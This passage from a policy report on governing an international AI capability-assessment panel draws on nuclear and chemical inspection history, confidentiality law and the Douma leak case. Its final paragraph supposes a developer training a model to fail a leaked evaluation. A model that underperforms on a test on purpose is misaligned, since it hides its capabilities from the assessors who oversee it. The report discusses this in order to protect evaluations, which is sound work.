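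The system has lasted. ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) records 108 inspections in 2023 and no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. The agency carried out 119 inspections with 98 inspectors in 2025, and trained ten new Argentine inspectors in October 2026.

A clean record might mean that both countries are honest, or that the inspectors are missing something. Two neighbours could also agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA reduces that risk by applying safeguards in both countries under a four-party agreement. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes many meetings to coordinate the work with the IAEA and the national authorities. On an AI panel, the six assessors from other states provide a similar outside check.

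The panel could use crossed inspection, in which inspectors from each state check the other, only for the scores and the test design. A Brazilian who counts uranium in an Argentine plant learns little that Brazil could use against Argentina, but one state's attack records would be far more useful to the other.

### Joint crews over rival territory

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take photographs. If the observing state brought its own aircraft, the observed state could normally put two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus another monitor for each station that controlled a camera or other sensor. Both sides signed a report before the visitors left, and every member received it within seven days. A state that prohibited a flight had to give its reasons at the time, then send a written explanation to all the other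 members within seven days.

Members of the Open Skies Treaty had made 1,500 flights by early October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). Both the observing and the observed state received the pictures, and other members could buy copies. Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, considers the images' authenticity largely undisputed for this reason. The observed state also had an officer beside the camera, which made it hard for that state to accuse the observing state of faking a photograph.

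An AI panel could copy this procedure when it runs the test. One national of A and one of B would sit at each control station, and both would sign the fingerprint of the finished record before anyone left. Neither would need to read the record. If A later handed the readers an altered version, its fingerprint would not match the signed one.

The joint crews prevented arguments about the pictures but not about where the aircraft could go. From May 2010 Russia rejected flight plans that came within ten kilometres of Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia that Russia recognises as a state. Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing all flights over its territory that involved Russia. In 2018 Georgia's veto stopped every member's flights for the year, including those unrelated to the dispute. In September 2019 Russia refused part of an American flight over a large military exercise, although the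 route was in an agreed plan, according to the Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative American think tank. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia left in December 2021.

The Georgian veto is the most useful warning for the panel. If A and B had to reapprove the reading room's rules every year, either could close the room over an unrelated dispute. The rules should stay in force until both agree to change them.

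### The commission with two members on each side

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in more troops or weapons, except as replacements. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was responsible for checking compliance. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both allies of the Soviet Union. "Neutral" meant only that a country's forces had not fought in the war. The inspection teams were also split evenly between the two sides' nominees.

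*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how quickly this failed. In August 1953 the northern side asked for an investigation of three prison camps in the South. The members could not agree on the outcome, so they submitted no joint report.

In October the UN Command asked for a search of an airfield at Uiju in North Korea, where it believed the North had hidden smuggled fighter aircraft in shipping containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. When a team went, it inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area, and found no containers. The Swiss member asked for the base's flight log to check whether the fighters there had arrived after the armistice, but the commander refused. The Czechoslovak members wanted to report that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign this, and again the commission sent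 no report.

Restrictions on inspectors added to the problems caused by the even split. The North required inspectors to give two hours' notice and let them check only the transports that the authorities had announced. The Swedish delegate told the commission, "In the North, the inspection teams have seen and heard nothing." The South imposed similar restrictions from April 1954. Jonsson relies mainly on Swedish, Swiss, South Korean and American accounts, which are probably less favourable to the Polish and Czechoslovak members than those members' own records would be.

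The Swiss reportedly wanted to add a fifth member so that the commission would have an odd number. The evidence is third-hand, since Ivanov (1955), the Soviet ambassador to North Korea, wrote down what the foreign minister said he had heard from the Chinese ambassador. A fifth member could have broken a tied vote on the Uiju report but could not have made the base commander hand over his flight log.

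On 31 May 1956 the UN Command suspended the inspections in the South, and by 12 June all the teams had withdrawn. The Command called the suspension a "remedial step" justified by the other side's violations, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the US State Department's published records. A year later it also stopped observing the ban on new weapons. The deadlock had become an excuse for abandoning the limits the commission was supposed to check.

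### Disagreement over the finding

The twelve-person panel has six outsiders, so it is better placed than the Korean commission, but its members may still vote with their governments. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, compared the judges' non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 with countries' votes in the UN General Assembly, and found that the judges divide in similar ways to their home states. This comparison leaves out the cases on which all the judges agreed. Judges may also sincerely share their country's outlook, though that would bias a finding just as much as obedience would.

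Suppose A's three nationals always vote that the model is safe and B's three always vote that it is dangerous. The six outsiders then decide. If each has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, they produce a correct majority 90% of the time, a tie 8% of the time and a wrong majority 2% of the time. If the evidence is so unclear that each has only a 50% chance of being right, they tie 31% of the time.

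The outsiders won't be fully independent, because only three of them will read the raw outputs and the other three must rely on what those readers report. If two readers make the same mistake, they may mislead most of the panel. The panel should therefore publish how many readers supported each yes-or-no answer, since an answer that all three support deserves more confidence than one that only two support.

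A seventh outsider would prevent ties in this example, but a tie is sometimes the accurate result when the evidence is unclear. The panel could then report that it had not established whether the capability was present. It should avoid what happened after Uiju, when a dispute over the conclusion kept even the agreed observations out of any report. The assessors could first sign a statement of facts, such as how many runs succeeded and which records A withheld, and then vote separately on each claim behind the finding. A government that rejected the conclusion would still have to address the facts its own nationals had signed.

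Each assessor should also write and seal a judgment before the group discusses the case. If an assessor later changes their mind, the panel can ask whether an argument persuaded them or their home government pressured them.

A dissent should identify the claim it rejects and give reasons. Some of those reasons may describe the attack, so the dissenter could write a public version and a full one. The panel could keep the full version under the same three-of-five rule as the evidence. One national of A and one reader could have seven days to mark dangerous passages in the public version, but could not change the vote or remove the conclusion. The neutral board that hears objections to assessors could settle disputes over what to cut.

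Deciding whether to publish assessors' names is harder. If an assessor votes that their own country's model is dangerous, other governments have very good reason to believe it, but the assessor would be right to fear going home. The panel could publish only the totals and let each assessor decide whether to sign publicly. This would give some protection in a divided vote, but none in a unanimous one, because the totals would reveal how everyone voted.

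## Confidentiality duties, immunity and the response to a leak

The three readers will still remember the attack method after the panel votes, so keeping it secret will depend largely on the confidentiality promise each of them has signed. An international official who breaks such a promise may face no penalty beyond dismissal, which is not possible if the reader's job has already ended.

### Confidentiality at the IAEA

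Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their official duties. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, published as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), places a similar duty on the agency, which may give specific information about a state's inspections only to its Board and to staff who need it for their work.

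An older, stricter rule, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), lets an employee share confidential information only with the Director General and with colleagues whom the Director General has authorised to have it. An AI panel should copy this wording because it doesn't let assessors decide for themselves which colleagues need to know.

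Article VII.F does not mention former staff, so the IAEA relies on undertakings that continue after people leave. The Statute lets the agency dismiss staff under regulations made by its Board, but gives it no power to fine or imprison anyone. Iran cited Article VII.F against the agency in 2021, according to the Iranian state news agency, IRNA (2021). IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) reports Iran's later allegation that leaks helped saboteurs.

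### Confidentiality at the OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires every OPCW job description to specify which confidential information the employee needs. The OPCW must tell a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities in that state.

The Annex forbids staff to disclose secrets even after they leave, with no time limit, but the secrecy agreement each of them signs covers only their employment and the following five years. Five years may be long enough to protect details of a software flaw that companies can fix, but it is too short for instructions for making a dangerous virus. An AI assessor's agreement should therefore last until the panel formally releases the evidence.

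Under the confidentiality policy adopted by the OPCW (2017), the Director-General can suspend an employee who is under investigation, stop their pay or cut off their access to information. If the investigation finds a breach, serving staff face discipline under the staff rules. For former staff, the penalties are a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of financial entitlements such as those from its provident fund.

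If a breach involves both a state and the organisation, the dispute goes to a Confidentiality Commission. States nominate its 20 members, four from each of five regions, but the members serve in a personal capacity. They try mediation first and, if that fails, issue non-binding recommendations. Two states in dispute can agree in advance to accept a binding decision instead. The commission still meets regularly, and OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) covers its 2025 session.

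Under the Annex, the OPCW is also not liable for leaks by its staff. If an AI body adopted the same rule and an assessor leaked a developer's method, the developer could not recover its losses from the body. The developer could try to sue the assessor, who would rarely have enough money to pay.

### Why a leaker may escape prosecution

International staff have immunity from prosecution for official acts, so that governments cannot punish them for doing their jobs. Without it, a government could arrest an assessor for reporting that its model was dangerous. But the IAEA's Statute grants staff only the privileges they need to work independently, and the OPCW's Director-General can waive immunity after a serious breach. The OPCW's policy allows a waiver only if the organisation has established who was responsible and someone has suffered damage. This test is hard to meet in espionage cases,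 because a state that receives a secret method may use it without anyone noticing.

Even after a waiver, a prosecutor needs a law that the leaker has broken. Many espionage laws protect only a country's own secrets, and the panel's evidence may belong to someone else. In the 1990s, an expert group of the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW recommended asking member states again to study whether their courts could try someone whose immunity had been waived. The OPCW's policy says states should take legal action but leaves each state to decide whether its courts have jurisdiction.

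### Three Soviet employees of the UN

American courts have considered immunity claims several times. On 4 March 1949 the FBI arrested Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet citizen in the UN's Headquarters Planning Office, along with Judith Coplon, an analyst at the US Justice Department. The indictment accused him of trying to obtain defence documents through her. He claimed diplomatic immunity and refused to enter a plea.

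In *United States v. Coplon* (1949), Judge Rifkind rejected every possible source of immunity for Gubitchev. American law protected UN employees only for official acts, and the UN Charter gave them only the privileges they needed to work independently. Neither covered spying, which was not part of Gubitchev's job. His Soviet diplomatic passport did not give him immunity either, because the State Department had told the Soviet embassy that he had no diplomatic status, and American courts do not review such decisions. Rifkind noted that a convention proposed by the UN General Assembly also limited junior officials' immunity from prosecution to what they did and said in their official capacity.

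A jury convicted both defendants in March 1950. The court sentenced Gubitchev to 15 years in prison but suspended the sentence on condition that he leave the country, and he sailed home that month. An appeal court later overturned Coplon's conviction, partly because the FBI had arrested her without a warrant.

Igor Melekh, a Soviet translator at the UN, also claimed immunity after his arrest for espionage in 1960. He lost in two rulings, in November 1960 and March 1961, both reported in *United States v. Melekh et al* (1966). Soon after the second ruling, the government dropped the charges on condition that he leave the country.

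The third case, reported in *United States v. Egorov et al* (1967), concerned Ivan Egorov, who worked in UN personnel. A court refused him immunity on 7 October 1963. Within days, the United States exchanged him and his wife for two Americans held in the Soviet Union, the priest Walter Ciszek and the student Marvin Makinen.

None of the three men served a prison sentence. Rejecting immunity gave the American government prisoners it could expel or exchange, which was useful but probably did little to deter Moscow. If A caught one of B's recruits, A would have similar reasons to make a deal.

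The three men were also accused of seeking American secrets outside their UN work. But an assessor would receive the panel's evidence as part of the job, and might argue that handling it was an official act. Rifkind's reasoning suggests that this argument should fail, because passing evidence to an outsider is not part of an assessor's duties. A court in another country does not have to follow an American judge, however, so the treaty creating the panel should state that unauthorised disclosure is never an official act.

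### Making disclosure a crime

The host country's law matters most, because the assessors will work there. Austria, which hosts the IAEA, has traditionally punished secret intelligence work only when it harms Austria. In 2024, after the arrest of a former Austrian intelligence officer accused of spying for Russia, the justice minister proposed extending the law to cover spying on international organisations in Austria. The Netherlands, which hosts the OPCW, widened its espionage law in May 2025 to cover some sensitive information that is not a state secret. Dutch prosecutors must still show that the person knowingly endangered an interest the law protects. The panel should choose a host whose law clearly covers the panel's evidence, or ask the host to change its law before the first case.

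The panel would have four main ways to deter a leak after that:

| Measure | Whom it could deter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic waiver of immunity | Assessors who remain within reach of a court | A could invent a leak in order to arrest an assessor |
| A treaty duty to make disclosure a crime | Anyone who lives in or visits a state that enforces it | B could pass the law and never use it against its own recruit |
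| Prosecution by the home state | Assessors who sell evidence to criminals or a third government | B could prosecute an assessor for an unwelcome vote |
| Limits on later employment | Assessors who want a career in AI | B could secretly compensate its recruit |

An AI treaty could close the largest gap by requiring each party to make leaks a crime, including when its citizens commit them abroad, and to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its parties to criminalize chemical weapons activities, including those of their citizens abroad. Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens, so one of B's nationals could still escape prosecution by going home, though the access plan limits what that person would know.

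A reader's immunity should be waived automatically only after the neutral board that hears objections to assessors has found good evidence of a leak. Otherwise A could accuse a reader of leaking just before a vote and arrest the reader before anyone had examined the claim. Any trial should take place outside A and B.

Employment limits are easier to enforce if the panel withholds some pay until they end. If a reader earned $500,000 a year for two years and the panel withheld a fifth, a reader who leaked could lose $200,000. This might deter someone from briefing a competitor for a consulting fee, but it would hardly deter a government that wanted the attack method.

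### The Douma disclosures

The best-documented case of disclosure by inspectors began with a reported chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France responded with air strikes on Syrian government sites. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission went to Syria to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but it had no authority to say who had used them.

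On 1 March 2019 the mission reported "reasonable grounds" for believing that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019). The chemical was probably chlorine, and it could have come from two yellow cylinders found at the scene. Whether the cylinders had been dropped from the air mattered politically, because the rebels had no aircraft. Syria and Russia maintained that rebels had staged the attack.

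In May 2019 an unpublished engineering assessment appeared on the website of a group of academics critical of the case against Syria. It concluded that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Press reports named the author as Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. According to SABC News, the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said the mission had left the document out of its report because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's remit.

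The OPCW began an inquiry in July 2019. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), based partly on interviews with 29 people, found that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality rules. The report calls them Inspectors A and B. Here they are called the engineer and the drafter, to avoid confusion with the rival states in the running example.

The engineer who wrote the leaked assessment helped the mission in Damascus but was not a member of it. In July 2018 he contacted companies, without permission, about a study of the cylinders, and the mission's leader told him to stop. He then asked university professors to do the work and let them believe the OPCW had officially engaged them. He later told a senior official, who did not know about the order to stop, that he would give the professors only public material, and obtained written permission.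 A forensic examination of the USB drive he gave the professors found documents and images that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected, its top level. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

The drafter belonged to the mission and helped write its interim report. He raised concerns about a draft but then agreed in writing to the published version. After leaving the OPCW in August 2018, he continued to discuss highly protected information with staff and tried to persuade them to challenge the final report.

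The inquiry called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated", but could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website. Both men refused to cooperate. The report does not accuse either of working for a government, and it announces no penalty. The OPCW promised to require training, have staff confirm in writing each year that they understood their duties, and review its rules.

### How the organisation and its critics answered

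The OPCW argued that neither man had seen enough to judge the final result. The engineer had no access to the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the work of three outside experts who studied the cylinders. The mission did most of its analysis in the last seven months, after the engineer had stopped helping and the drafter had left.

Antiwar.com's *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) criticised the confidentiality inquiry for not addressing the substance of the leaks. Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW’s Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) argued that further documents, published by WikiLeaks, showed inspectors complaining that senior officials had excluded them and distorted evidence. Both outlets strongly opposed the Western account of Douma, but they were right that a confidentiality inquiry could not settle an engineering dispute.

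The inquiry's independence was also limited. In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Melono (2020) said she had led it with the help of two outside investigators. The forensic evidence about the USB drive is strong whoever led the inquiry, but the judgment that the two critics had played minor roles is weaker because it came from the organisation they were criticising.

Henderson, a former inspector, told an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020 that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had taken place, according to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020). He denied being a whistleblower, praised the OPCW's staff and asked for science and engineering to settle the question. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* reports that the investigative website Bellingcat and other outside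 experts reviewed the leaked documents and concluded that they did not undermine the finding.

Nobody has measured how much the leaks reduced trust in the finding. Syria and Russia had denied the attack from the start, but the leaks let both governments cite doubts from inside the OPCW. In its *Note Verbal* (2020), the Syrian Mission to the OPCW put formal questions about the inquiry to the organisation and asked it to publish them.

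In January 2023 a different OPCW team, which did have authority to name those responsible, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The finding addressed the engineer's main objection, but it came almost four years after the original report. The team also belonged to the same organisation, and Syria had refused it access. If a panel took that long to answer a dissent about an AI model, few people would still be using the model.

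### Separating protest from espionage

Under the OPCW's policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach. The person's intention, the damage and any private gain affect only how serious the breach is. An AI panel needs a similarly broad rule, because a working attack method is just as dangerous when someone publishes it with good intentions. But the panel should not punish every breach in the same way.

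A spy usually gives information secretly to one government and hopes the panel never finds out, while a protester wants other people to know about the problem. The engineer had concealed his work from the mission's leader, but he later circulated his conclusions and reportedly said he was happy that they had become public. These signs are useful but easy to fake, since B's recruit could publish an angry letter with an attack method attached and claim to be a whistleblower.

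After a leak, the panel should look mainly at what the person disclosed and to whom. A staff member who tells a journalist that the panel ignored evidence of a dangerous capability breaks a rule and may need to be disciplined, but does not help anyone attack a network. Giving the journalist the model's commands could help someone attack a network, and should be a crime even if the staff member meant well. Secretly giving those commands to a government should carry the heaviest penalty.

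### A protected channel for dissent

Assessors are less likely to go to the press if they can get a fair hearing inside the panel. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an ordinary inspection report may include inspectors' differing observations. The final dissent proposed for the AI panel would serve the same purpose, but assessors also need a way to raise concerns before the vote.

A complaint should go to someone who is cleared to read the evidence and whom the panel's director cannot dismiss. The neutral board could appoint two technical reviewers from the roster who have not worked on the case. They should answer the complaint in writing within perhaps ten days, and the panel should not vote until they have. Their answer must address the technical argument, whatever they think of the person making it.

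The reviewers also need to see evidence that the dissenter may not have seen. In the Douma case, the engineer might have changed his mind after reading the outside experts' work, or found a mistake in it. Secrecy prevented outsiders from learning which would have happened. On the AI panel, an assessor who sees only scores might object to something that the raw outputs would explain. The reviewers could tell the assessor whether the outputs resolve the objection, after checking them, without revealing the method.

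Dissenters may want outside help, as the engineer did. The panel could let them choose a specialist from the roster of cleared readers, and that specialist could study the evidence in the reading room. Former assessors should also be able to submit objections, but they should not receive new evidence.

The channel must also protect people from retaliation. Assessors should keep their pay and their place on the roster after an honest complaint, even if the reviewers reject it. If the director removes an assessor within a year of their complaint, the director should have to prove to the neutral board that the complaint was not the reason. A and B should learn that a complaint exists and whether the reviewers accepted it, but not who made it. Telling them this much would stop the director from burying a complaint, though in such a small group the two governments might guess who made it.

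### Responding to a leak

The Douma inquiry took about seven months. An AI panel would have to act much faster, especially if someone could already be using the leaked method. It could follow five steps:

1. **Contain the damage.** Within hours, the panel closes the reading room and pauses access to the affected files. It warns whoever can fix the flaw, usually the software's maker, before making a public announcement that might lead more attackers to it. If a newspaper has the method, the panel asks it to publish the story without the technical details.
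2. **Establish who had access.** Investigators compare the leaked material with the access logs and interview everyone who could have seen it, including interpreters, technicians and the developer's own staff. If three readers and 30 of the developer's employees had seen the method, and each was equally likely to have leaked it, the chance that a reader was responsible would be only 9%.
3. **Tell the affected state.** The panel tells A within a day what has leaked and what it has done in response. It tells B that there has been a leak but does not repeat the contents. The OPCW's policy has a similar division, with a full report for those directly involved and an edited one for other states.
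4. **Replace the assessor.** If the evidence points to one person, a reserve with the same skill takes over. The suspended assessor should keep their pay until the investigation ends, because they may be innocent and will still remember the evidence. If investigators clear them, the panel should say so publicly. The OPCW's policy calls for a statement clearing the person in the investigation report, but does not require the organisation to publish it.
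5. **Decide whether the finding stands.** The neutral board decides whether the person could have altered the evidence or misled the other assessors. A leak alone should not stop a vote or cancel a finding, or A could leak its own evidence to avoid an unwelcome result.

For the last step, the board could begin by removing the suspect's vote and answers. Suppose the panel found the model dangerous by nine votes to three, and all three readers, including the suspect, agreed on every claim. Without the suspect, the vote would be eight to three and two readers would still support each claim, so the finding could probably stand. If the original vote was seven to five, it would become six to five, and the suspect may also have influenced the three outsiders who could not read the outputs, so a fresh team should repeat the work.

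If the work is repeated, three more people will learn the method. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, going from three readers to six would raise the chance of at least one leak from about 3% to about 6%. There should be enough people for the second team. With all three original readers excluded, each skill group would still have four people. If each had a 60% chance of being available, the panel could fill all three seats 93% of the time.

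The new team of readers should receive the original records, whose fingerprints were signed by nationals of A and B during the test, but not the first team's answers. If the test design has also leaked, A's developer may have trained the model to fail that test, and the new team would need a different one to establish what the model can do now.
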